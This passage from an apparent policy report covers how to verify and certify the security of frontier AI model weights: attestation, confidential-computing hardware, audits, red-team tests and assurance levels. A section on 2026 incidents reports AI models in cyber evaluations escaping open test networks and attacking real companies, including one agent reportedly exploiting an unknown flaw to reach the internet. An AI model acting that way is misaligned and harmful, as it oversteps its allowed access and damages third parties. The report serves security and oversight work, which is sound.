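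If a developer fixes a serious flaw in its loader but leaves the old version's hash on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw. The developer therefore has to remove the old hash as well as install the new version. An examiner can test this by trying to obtain a key with a retired version.

A machine running the right version may change later. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a single check at startup, so the report will not show that an attacker broke into the running program an hour later. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for continuous attestation, with a log that shows any tampering. Repeated checks would catch some changes, but not an attack that leaves the measured files untouched.

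The draft also warns about composition attacks, in which an attacker combines permitted operations to do something nobody approved. For example, one operation might copy a block of weights into working memory for the model's calculations, and another might send the contents of working memory to the user to deliver the model's answers. Both are harmless in normal use, but an attacker who controls their order could run the second straight after the first and receive the weights.

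Thiergart and colleagues say that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. They describe two possible solutions:

- The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024.
- Engineers could fuse many operations into one larger program and verify that it cannot leak, either alone or combined with others. This would not need the chip maker's help, but could be harder for the developer to build.

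The draft lists the feasibility of both for training and for research on a model's internals as an open question.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges a similar limit. Its design releases model keys only after attestation, but it does not cover vulnerabilities in the application or the security of networks and storage outside the protected area.

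### A chip's report does not include its address

Attestation identifies the chip and its software, but normally not the building it is in. If someone moved an approved server from Frankfurt to another country, its signing key and software hashes would stay the same. A certificate that names authorised places therefore needs separate evidence of each chip's address, such as an inspection that matches the chips' identities to the racks.

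The developer should also accept reports only from chips on that inspected list. If the key server accepts any genuine chip of the right model, an attacker could buy one, install the approved loader and receive the key on a machine in their own laboratory. The loader's protections would still be in place, but the attacker would have unlimited time and physical access to defeat them.

### Signing a model file is a different kind of evidence

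Model signing is easy to confuse with attestation because both use hashes and digital signatures. As in code signing, the developer signs hashes of the model's files, and anyone can then check that the files came from the developer and have not changed since.

The signature does not show where copies of the model are. A thief's exact copy has the same hashes as the original, so it passes the same check, and it still works if the thief deletes the signature. The signature would also remain valid if the developer published the model openly.

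Signing is still useful inside the boundary. A loader could reject any weights without a valid signature, which would stop someone from substituting a sabotaged version after the developer signed the model. Signed records could also show which checkpoint a fine-tuned model came from, which would help an examiner decide which files a certificate covers. They would not reveal a file that somebody left out.

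### What accelerators could do in late 2026

The SL5 draft requires the accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. The table compares its requirements with what Thiergart and colleagues and NVIDIA report about NVIDIA's chips:

| Requirement in the draft | Position on NVIDIA's accelerators |
|---|---|
| A built-in identity and attestation | Blackwell has both. |
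| Memory isolation under the accelerator's own control | On Blackwell, this depends on a protected area in the host processor. |
| A check that only authorised code runs | On Blackwell, this also depends on the host processor. |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | NVIDIA offers this for up to eight Blackwell chips and advertises it for a rack of 72 in the next generation. |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. |

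A certifier has to assess an accelerator and its host processor together, because the accelerator depends on the processor, and an attacker who defeats the processor's protection may also break the accelerator's isolation. NVIDIA's attestation service checks a Blackwell accelerator's report alongside measurements from an AMD or Intel processor.

The eight-chip limit also matters for the largest models. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, K3's published files would leave only 40 of the 1,600 gigabytes for users' conversations and everything else.

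NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system, whose main version, the NVL72, joins 72 accelerators and 36 processors in one rack, addresses this limit. NVIDIA calls it the first trusted execution environment to cover an entire rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every data connection among the chips. According to Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026), the system was entering volume production by the middle of the year and was due to reach customers in the autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with it.

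A whole frontier model could therefore fit inside one protected area. That area includes the host processors, so its security still seems to depend on them, although NVIDIA now makes them too. The claims about Vera Rubin's protection come from NVIDIA and press reports, so a certifier would want an independent laboratory to test them.

Access to this kind of hardware is spreading. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026. It lets frontier developers run protected models on dedicated physical servers owned by someone else. Habryka worried about a similar case, in which a cloud provider's staff control the machines that hold a developer's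 weights.

Speed is becoming less of an obstacle to using confidential computing. NVIDIA reports that Blackwell keeps up to 98% of its normal inference performance with confidential computing switched on. The slowdown is greater for work that arrives in many small pieces or moves a lot of data between the processor and the accelerator.

An examiner would also have to assess different evidence from different manufacturers. Gekker and colleagues write that the industry has no common standard for checking that different kinds of protected hardware are secure and working as intended. A developer that serves one model on several clouds may need a separate examination for each type of chip, and the certificate would be only as reliable as the weakest examination.

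### Physical attacks

Commercial confidential computing mainly protects against attackers who control a server's software. In 2025, academic researchers published attacks that also used physical access to the hardware. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered data that the processor was supposed to protect. In some cases, they obtained keys used to sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

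The vendors' reply is consistent with their documentation, and a certifier can learn from it what the product does not cover. But the exclusion is serious for a certificate about weights, because the strongest attackers RAND describes can bribe a technician or tamper with equipment before delivery. An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge a report for a machine running any software they like. If the key server accepts the report, the attacker receives the key to the weights.

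The developer has to fill this gap with locked rooms, guards, inspections and a list of accepted chips. Attestation can reduce the number of people a certifier has to trust, but someone still has to monitor anyone who can open the server.

### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, an accelerator inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, meant to protect against both software leaks and physical attacks. Unlike an ordinary accelerator, it would have no operating system or drivers and could perform only the fixed operations that a language model needs to produce answers.

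The chip's memory would have two separate parts, one for the weights, which the developer would write once, and one for inputs, intermediate results and outputs. Fixed circuits would let the chip use the weights in calculations but give it no way to copy them into the second part. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything outside its permitted operations.

This design would help with composition attacks, because no permitted operation would copy the weights. It could also give a certifier stronger evidence, because engineers might be able to prove mathematically that no sequence of commands exports the weights. Such a proof is probably impractical for a general-purpose processor with billions of transistors.

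The enclosure would detect an intrusion and erase its secrets, as the best HSMs do, but it would have to resist much stronger attackers than FIPS 140-3 was designed to address. AI accelerators make this difficult. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that they produce far more heat than traditional computing hardware, and the enclosure has to release that heat without giving attackers a way in. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that fast connections between chips also have to cross the enclosure, and that there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

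Gekker and colleagues suggest that the module should lose less than 10% of normal performance. They report that leading firms estimate it would take 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against state-level attackers. They cite a short book chapter from 2023 for this, so the figure is a weak basis for predicting a delivery date. The estimate also covers only tamper resistance, while the full module needs a new accelerator, an interface, and a system for managing keys and updates.

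Several problems would remain even if the hardware worked:

- **Outputs.** Nobody has shown how to set a useful limit on what a model's answers reveal about it.
- **Updates.** The developer has to be able to fix the module's firmware without opening a way in or breaking attestation. It also has to decide who holds the keys that approve updates, since whoever holds them might be able to undo the protection.
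- **Scale.** A large model may need many modules, and the connections between them would need protection too.
- **Training.** Weights that the developer writes once suit a finished model, but reinforcement learning replaces them constantly.

Other designs tie a model to its hardware more directly. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes using tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint, so that a model runs correctly only on one particular chip. It also describes chips from Taalas that have the weights built permanently into their circuits and produce about 17,000 tokens a second per user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU.

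With chips like these, a certifier could count copies of the model partly by counting chips. But the weights would have to reach the chip designers and the factory before the first chip was made, so the authorised boundary would have to include both.

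## What outside testers and auditors can establish

Attestation cannot reveal a forgotten backup, an engineer with a portable drive or a cable in the wrong socket, so an examiner has to look for those directly. They can check the developer's controls and records, try to steal something, or watch the boundary all year. These examinations support quite different conclusions:

| Examination | What the examiner does | What a good result supports | What stays open |
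|---|---|---|---|
| Control audit | Compares the list of copies with the machines, and checks access records | The controls existed, and staff used them during the period | Whether they would stop a capable thief |
| Attack test | Tries to get dummy data out | A team with this skill, access and time found no way out | Whether a better or more patient team would |
| Continuous monitoring | Measures outgoing data and watches for changes in settings | Nothing above the limit left through the monitored exits | Exits that nobody monitors |

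A developer could describe any of the three as an independent security assessment, so a certificate should state which one took place.

### Checking copies and records

RAND's table of controls for model weights is a reasonable starting list for an auditor. It includes a central inventory of production models, role-based access, encryption in storage and in transit, separate network segments for machines that process weights, and storage on secure servers instead of local devices. An auditor can quickly confirm that a control exists, but to confirm that it worked throughout a year, they need records and must test them.

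The auditor should start with the developer's inventory of model weights. RAND's wording covers only models in production, so the auditor should also ask for checkpoints, test copies and retired models. They can then pick entries from the list and find the files, and pick machines and look for unlisted files. Searching the machines matters more, because a forgotten copy won't be on the list. Storage totals can help find one. If a server has 40 terabytes in use and the listed files account for 34, the developer has to explain the other six, which is enough space for Kimi K3 at 16 bits per number.

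Access logs are usually too long to read in full, so auditors sample them. Suppose a year's log contains a million reads of weight files. An auditor who draws 300 at random and finds them all properly authorised can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the reads were unauthorised. That could still leave almost 10,000 unauthorised reads, and a thief may need only one. A sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including any particular read.

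Sampling logged events is a good way to find sloppy habits but is very likely to miss a single theft. The auditor should examine every event that is both rare and dangerous, such as a new copy, a key released to an unfamiliar machine or an emergency override, and sample only the routine reads. Comparing logs from unrelated systems also helps, because an intruder who altered the file server's log may not have altered the door-lock records.

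Some controls are easy to test directly. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, checking that the host computer cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. An outside auditor could repeat both checks. The draft also calls for guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes where protected material is in open storage, which the auditor could test by setting off the alarm and timing the response.

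There are no agreed written procedures for this work yet. Gekker and colleagues say that organisations and regulators lack practical ways to verify compliance with even the existing frameworks. They also warn that companies may optimise for whatever auditors measure without becoming much harder to steal from.

### Trying to get a dummy model out

To test whether an attacker could steal the weights, an examiner can try to extract a dummy file that has the size and format of real weights but is filled with random numbers. Real weights are a poor choice because a successful test would itself be an exfiltration. Random numbers barely compress, so the amount that arrives outside shows how much data passed through the exit. The developer keeps the dummy file under the same controls as the real model and authorises the attempt in writing.

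To test an egress limit, take the cap of 27 MB a day that would keep 10 GB from leaving within a year. The examiner could:

- send data from inside as fast as possible for a whole day, and count what arrives outside;
- repeat this over many connections at once, because a limit that applied to each connection separately would let 100 of them carry 2.7 GB;
- restart the limiting device halfway through, in case its count goes back to zero;
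- try the exits that the device does not control, such as the backup service, the software update server and the disposal of broken disks.

These attempts also test the alarms and could replace some of the guesswork about the chance of detection. If the security team notices 18 of 20 attempts, its true detection rate for attempts of that kind is probably between 68% and 99%. A real thief would likely avoid detection more often than the testers, who have a deadline and less reason to be careful. The result also means little if the security team knew which week to watch. Gekker and colleagues want test specifications to state when testers may work without the security team's knowledge.

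### What a failed attack proves

Testers can prove that a route out exists by carrying out a successful attack. If their attacks fail, there may still be a route they missed, so how reassuring the result is depends on how likely they were to find one.

Suppose an examiner starts out thinking there is an even chance that the system has a hole big enough for the weights. The attack then fails:

| Chance that this team would find the hole, if there is one | Chance that there is a hole, after the team fails |
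|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 10% | 47% |

The figures are made up, but the pattern is general. A weak team's failure to break in barely changes the estimate of how secure the system is. One failed attack can also be good evidence that the system is secure against criminals but almost no evidence that it is secure against a state, because the team may be likely to find the holes a criminal would use and unlikely to find the others a state could use.

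A certificate that cites a failed attack should therefore state who attacked, for how long, with what access and under what restrictions. If the developer barred the team from phoning its staff, the test does not cover deception by phone. Gekker and colleagues report that organisations often give test teams too few resources, restrict what the teams may attack, or have no way to enforce repairs. The researchers also ask for rules on weaknesses that a team finds but cannot exploit during the test. A certifier should count these as findings, since an attacker with another six months might be able to exploit them.

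### Which attackers a test can imitate

According to Gekker and colleagues, companies can generally buy tests that imitate OC3 and some OC4 attackers, although they are often expensive. No commercial service can fully simulate OC5 attackers.

Ten people working for eight weeks put in about one and a half person-years. A three-year OC5 operation would take 3,000 person-years, about 2,000 times as much. The state behind it may also have agents inside the company and a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker.

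Testers can partly make up for this by starting further in. Gekker and colleagues propose giving the team what a state would probably have obtained for itself:

- an insider's login;
- a foothold on the network, as if the team had used a zero-day;
- physical access to the building;
- full knowledge of how the system works.

The testing team might start with control of one serving machine and try to get the dummy file out from there. If the team fails, the examiner can say that the inner layers of security held against this team even though it started past the outer ones. The test does not show how likely a state attacker is to get that far, or whether the inner layers would stop techniques the team doesn't have.

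Governments could supply some of those techniques. Gekker and colleagues suggest government-led teams that draw on intelligence about attackers. Nevo, who also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The exercises would use zero-days, break-ins, deception and insider logins, and the government would make companies repair critical faults quickly.

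This is probably the only way to get close to an OC5 test, but it creates problems for a certificate. The agencies might classify their findings, leaving readers with only a pass or fail. They would also learn how to break into the companies, which a foreign customer or rival government would have good reason to dislike. The Chinese government may put little trust in a pass from an American agency.

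Finding a vulnerability is only useful if the developer fixes it. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a specification that requires developers to fix urgent vulnerabilities within two weeks and high-priority ones within four, followed by a retest. They also want criteria for when a fault calls for a redesign instead of another patch. The retest should include variations on the attack, because a patch may block only the exact route the testers used.

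They also recommend purple-teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together and share what they learn as they go. This is likely to improve security faster than a secret test, but it is weaker evidence for a certificate because the defenders know what attacks to expect.

### Whether assessments predict thefts

These assessments are of little use to an insurer or regulator unless good results are associated with fewer thefts. Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents.

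The last of these will be very hard to establish for weights. There are few frontier developers and few known thefts, and a developer may never find out that a state has stolen its weights. A ten-year study could therefore still have too few cases to support a conclusion.

Researchers can study the assessors more easily. They could plant known flaws in a test system and count how many each team finds, or send two teams to examine the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with six on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list. If it found roughly half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain unfound. This estimate will be too low if both teams look in the same obvious places, which is quite possible when they come from a small profession.

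### Watching the boundary all year

A developer can change its systems the day after an audit or attack test ends. Under continuous monitoring, the examiner would install their own counter on each exit, receive the key server's log as the server writes it, and get an alert when anyone changes the network settings or the list of approved software.

The counters and logs then have to be trustworthy. Gekker and colleagues suggest network equipment with a mathematical proof that it cannot send more than a set amount of data, and logging software with a proof that its records are complete. Both are research proposals. If they worked, an examiner could rely on the counter without trusting everyone who administers it.

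Human inspectors can also keep watch. The agenda cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two or more inspectors full-time at each operating reactor site. A resident inspector at a data centre could notice an unlisted drive or a propped-open door, which a byte counter would not detect.

Monitoring adds risk because each monitor is another machine connected to the boundary, and an attacker could take it over and send data out through it. A monitor's output should therefore be very small, and someone has to be on duty to read it.

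### Test networks that were open to the internet

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers learned that models had attacked real organisations during tests. Many of these tests took place in mock company networks that developers use to measure how well their models can hack. Irregular built the networks, which should have been closed, but some were connected to the internet.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a different kind of failure, a breach of the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent had reached the internet during a test by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. It says that it began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations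 on 27 July.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler gives the count as six affected runs out of 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, all six in Irregular's environment. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported the disclosure for the Associated Press. Details of the attacks appear in The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026):

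- Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into its production database.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into a real company's application.

The companies explained the failures differently. Anthropic said it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone" and did not blame its supplier, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. It attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed, that it did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated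 cyber action", and that no issues remained open.

OpenAI's connection to Irregular is less clear. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) links all three developers' incidents to Irregular, and The Blaze lists OpenAI's models among those that got out through Irregular's open connection. But Reuters describes the OpenAI agent as breaking out by itself, so the reports may refer to separate events.

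Irregular published a postmortem on 14 August. The Blaze reports that it explains the fault and the repairs but omits the total number of times a model attacked a real target. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of wording the postmortem so that several compromises sounded like one.

None of these accounts reports a loss of model weights. Anthropic says its evaluations run on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. The boundary left open was the one around the mock networks where the models' commands ran, so these incidents are not examples of weight exfiltration.

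These incidents are still good evidence that a declared boundary can be wrong, even when a specialist security company sets it up for experienced customers. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, so about three months passed before anyone found it. A sampling audit would probably have missed it, because an auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs out of the 141,006 would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

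A much simpler check might have worked. A small program on each test machine could have tried to contact an internet server every hour and raised an alarm if it succeeded. The same check should run at every exit that a weights certificate describes as closed. It would not have been enough in OpenAI's case, where, according to Reuters, the agent found a flaw that nobody knew about. An examiner needs attack tests to find such flaws.

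### Who chooses and pays the examiner

The SL5 draft allows a company's own security officer to approve its secure sites. An outsider has to treat that approval as a statement by the company, even if the officer is honest and competent.

Hiring an outside firm removes only part of the problem, because the developer still pays it and can choose a more lenient one next year. In a small field, one firm can also have many roles. Irregular sells assessments to frontier developers and governments, tests their models, and has staff who co-wrote the agenda that recommends more such work. Two of those co-authors also appear in the SL5 draft's acknowledgements. If Irregular later audited Anthropic's use of the confidential inference design that the two companies wrote together, it would be judging its own work.

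The agenda discloses that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind its rankings. RAND gave this disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check whether the method or recommendations favoured the authors' businesses. The disclosure and review make the agenda more credible, but its ranking of specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority still warrants a little caution.

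The agenda's own remedies would restrict firms like Irregular. It suggests separating auditing from advice, changing assessors regularly, and letting the government make spot checks. American law already separates auditing from advice for financial auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It recommends other ways to pay for audits, and a body that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

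These rules do not help if the developer refuses to let the examiner in. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. The refusal concerned model testing, not a weight security audit, but an auditor without legal powers depends on the same goodwill. A certificate should state what the examiner asked to see and did not get. Gekker and colleagues accept that companies have secrets to protect, but argue that secrecy should not limit the scope of an assessment, especially for high-risk systems.

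### Auditors as another way out

An examiner with deep access is also a target for people trying to steal the weights. The examiner's laptop may hold network diagrams, logins and a list of unfixed vulnerabilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the examiner's team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a shortened or redacted report, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators would see the full version.

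People who test a model's behaviour have a further problem, because they may want to run it without showing the developer their questions. One of the two would normally have to hand something over. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a trial by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) that avoided this with confidential computing:

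1. A researcher wrote the test program using made-up stand-ins for the model and the questions.
2. Both organisations read the program and signed the exact code.
3. The protected hardware produced an attestation report, which each side could check.
4. The model and the questions went in encrypted, and the program ran.
5. The researcher received the results, and the protected area shut down and erased what remained.

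With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. People spent nearly all of that time agreeing on what to run. Moving the files, running the program and returning the results took 71 seconds.

The trial showed that two organisations could follow this procedure, but only in a very easy case. The model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the test data was five rows of a biology dataset. The outside researcher could see the model's full architecture. Trask and colleagues also warn that larger groups of chips might leak information through the timing of their messages.

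A Google pilot in August 2026 was more realistic. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a proprietary Gemini Flash Lite model in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says Singapore's AI safety institute and the industry group MLCommons supplied non-public questions. The protected area was in Google's own cloud, so the secrecy of the evaluators' questions depended on attestation from machines that Google runs.

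Other bodies are also working on access. NIST is collaborating with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British think tank RUSI, draws on consultations with 39 experts.

An auditor of weight security needs logs, settings and access to the machines, but rarely the weights themselves. The same method might work for these. The developer and auditor could agree on a program that reads the complete access log inside a protected area and releases only the number and dates of unexplained entries. This would avoid the weakness of sampling without giving the auditor a copy of the log. The log would still come from the developer, so the auditor would need separate evidence that it was complete.

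### How long a finding holds

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding include its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. For example, a finding about an egress limit might assume that the room has only one outgoing cable. If someone installs a second cable, the finding lapses even if the certificate has not expired.

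A FIPS 140-3 certificate for a cryptographic device lists the hardware and firmware versions that the laboratory tested. A vendor that changes the firmware has to submit the change for review before it can assume that the certificate covers the new version. A small change needs less retesting than a large one. The same approach would suit the stable parts of a weights system, such as the loader that decrypts the weights or the device that enforces the egress limit, but it would not work for a list of copies that changes every hour.

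Brundage and colleagues therefore combine deep periodic audits, reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring. For weights, the schedule might look like this:

| What changes | How fast | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, staff vetting, rules on who approves transfers | Over years | A full audit each year |
| Attack methods | Over months | An attack test each quarter, the interval that Nevo proposes |
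| Models, types of chip, cloud providers | With each release or contract | A review before the change takes effect |
| Copies, keys, network settings | Daily or hourly | Automatic monitoring |

An assessor may learn something between checks that makes the certificate unsafe to rely on. The certifier should then suspend it until someone has investigated. Reasonable grounds would include:

- a readable copy of the weights outside the listed places;
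- a change to the key server's rules that the required people did not approve;
- an egress limit that someone has raised or bypassed, or a monitor that has stopped reporting;
- a newly published attack on the chips that the certificate relies on;
- research that shrinks the smallest usable copy below the size the examiner assumed;
- an urgent fault that the developer has not fixed by the deadline;
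- a refusal to let the examiner back in.

Certification could be suspended even if no weights had leaked and the developer had done nothing wrong. For example, if a new compression method halved the size of the smallest usable copy, the old limit might no longer be low enough. A certifier that treated every suspension as a scandal would give developers a strong reason to hide the events that lead to one. Automatic triggers for suspension and a duty to report such events within a fixed time would make hiding them harder.

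An investigation may also find that the boundary was open before the certificate took effect. If a fault like the one in Irregular's test networks had affected a weight boundary from April to July, a certificate issued in May would have been wrong from its first day. The certifier would have to backdate the withdrawal to that day, as a certification authority can when it revokes a signing certificate. It would also have to tell everyone who had relied on the certificate.

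## What assurance levels could mean for weights

A level on a certificate for weights could measure either the strength of the protection, meaning which attackers would fail, or confidence in the finding, meaning how likely the auditor is to be right. The two can differ widely. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. Another auditor could spend a week reading a company's documents and wrongly conclude that its safeguards are strong. A reader who sees only "level 4" cannot tell which of the two it measures.

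### Where existing scales fall

| Scale | How the protection changes at higher levels | How the examination changes at higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL1 to SL5 | It stops more capable attackers. | RAND sets no rule for an outside examiner. |
| FIPS 140-3, Levels 1 to 4 | Physical defences get stronger. | The vendor supplies more detailed evidence. |
| Common Criteria, EAL1 to EAL7 | It has to meet a rising minimum for resistance to attack. | The laboratory looks more deeply into the design and testing. |
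| Common Criteria, AVA_VAN 1 to 5 | It resists more capable attackers. | The laboratory searches harder for weaknesses. |
| EU scheme, "substantial" and "high" | It resists more capable attackers. | The AVA_VAN rating determines the search for weaknesses. |
| AAL-1 to AAL-4 | It need not change at all. | The auditor sees more and takes less on trust. |

RAND's benchmarks include some testing, with outside reviews at SL2, an elite outside attack team at SL3 and attempts to exfiltrate weights at SL4. But these are measures for the developer to take, and RAND does not specify how sure an outsider must be that the developer took them.

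Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products, comes closest to separating strength from confidence. The vendor writes down what the product protects and against what, and a laboratory examines the product against that claim. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) for the depth of the examination. It also has a separate rating for resistance to attack, called AVA_VAN, and each EAL includes a minimum rating:

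| Level | What the laboratory examines | Minimum AVA_VAN | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product's behaviour against its documentation, if necessary without the vendor's help | 1 | Basic, though the laboratory searches only for publicly known weaknesses before it tries some attacks |
| EAL2 | Also basic design information and the vendor's own test results | 2 | Basic |
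| EAL3 | Also the security of the place where the vendor develops the product | 2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Also the detailed design and some of the implementation, such as source code | 3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Also a more structured design, described in a partly formal notation | 4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Also a mathematical model of selected security rules | 5 | High |
| EAL7 | Also formal design evidence, and all of the vendor's test results instead of a sample | 5 | High |

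A vendor can raise one part of this package but cannot drop any. For example, EU rules on digital identity wallets, which Lexaris reproduces, call for EAL4 for the devices that protect a wallet's keys, but with an attack analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5 instead of the AVA_VAN.3 that EAL4 requires on its own. These devices therefore get a mid-level examination of their design but the most demanding search for weaknesses.

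The rating also determines which attacks a laboratory can ignore. According to FMV, the Swedish certification body, an examiner working at AVA_VAN.2 does not consider attacks that need moderate ability or more. A clean result at that rating is therefore no evidence of resistance to stronger attackers, because the examiner did not look for the weaknesses they would use.

The EU's certification scheme for IT products uses Common Criteria but reduces the result to one of two assurance levels, "substantial" or "high". According to MDIA's *Cybersecurity Act*, a summary from Malta's digital authority, "substantial" covers attackers with limited skills and resources. Prighter's *Cybersecurity Certification Framework*, a copy of the relevant articles, says "high" covers "state-of-the-art cyberattacks carried out by actors with significant skills and resources".

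The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires AVA_VAN 1 or 2 for a "substantial" certificate and 3, 4 or 5 for a "high" one. A product can therefore be certified "high" after an analysis aimed at enhanced-basic attackers, only one step above the lowest attacker grade. The scheme partly corrects for this by requiring any mark on the product to show the AVA_VAN rating as well.

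The scheme forbids vendors from assessing their own products, and the certificate must state whether it covers the whole product or only parts. These rules would suit weights. However, the scheme covers products, so a developer might use it for an encryption device or a loader but not for its whole authorised boundary. Ratings of 4 and 5 are available only for product types with agreed evaluation methods, except in exceptional cases that a national authority must approve. The parent law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), stresses that even a high level of certification cannot guarantee complete security. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) proposes replacing that law.

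### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to measure only confidence. Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and negligence but probably not deliberate deception, which the two upper levels are meant to address.

| Level | Duration | Access and methods | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Auditors query several versions of the model, read selected documents and interview key staff. They take the company's statements largely at face value. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
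| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Auditors see some of the model's internal workings, sample logs and records of computing use, repeat some of the company's tests and interview staff in several departments. | Sloppy practice; favourable results that the company picked selectively; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Auditors have full access to all models, monitor systems continuously and can examine any system or decision. | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
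| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams make unannounced visits, check hardware and logs for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. Even the highest figure is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A lack of access and suitable methods is probably a bigger obstacle than cost.

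In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon, and called both dates uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

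The upper levels also change who does the auditing. At AAL-3, the auditors' pay must not come from the audited company, and the conclusions rest on the assumption that at least one auditor is honest and competent. At AAL-4, the audit teams must be independent of each other, and governments would probably have to take part, partly because some of the evidence is secret.

Information security is only one of the four kinds of risk these levels cover. Much of the evidence at AAL-1 concerns how a model behaves. An auditor can learn whether a model helps with cyberattacks by sending it questions, but will learn almost nothing about where its weights are. To assess weight security, an auditor would need different evidence, gathered with the same degree of independence from the company.

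### A grid for weights

In the grid below, this report combines RAND's attackers with the four AALs. Neither RAND nor Brundage and colleagues propose this combination, and nobody has tested it on a real company. Each cell lists the evidence an examiner would need at that level, in addition to the evidence in the cells above it.

| Level | Claim: "withstands OC3 attackers" | Claim: "withstands OC5 attackers" |
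|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The developer's inventory of copies, network plans and written statements; interviews with security staff; a few days of trying to get a dummy file past the egress limit | The same documents, compared with the SL5 draft. They might disprove the claim but could not support it. |
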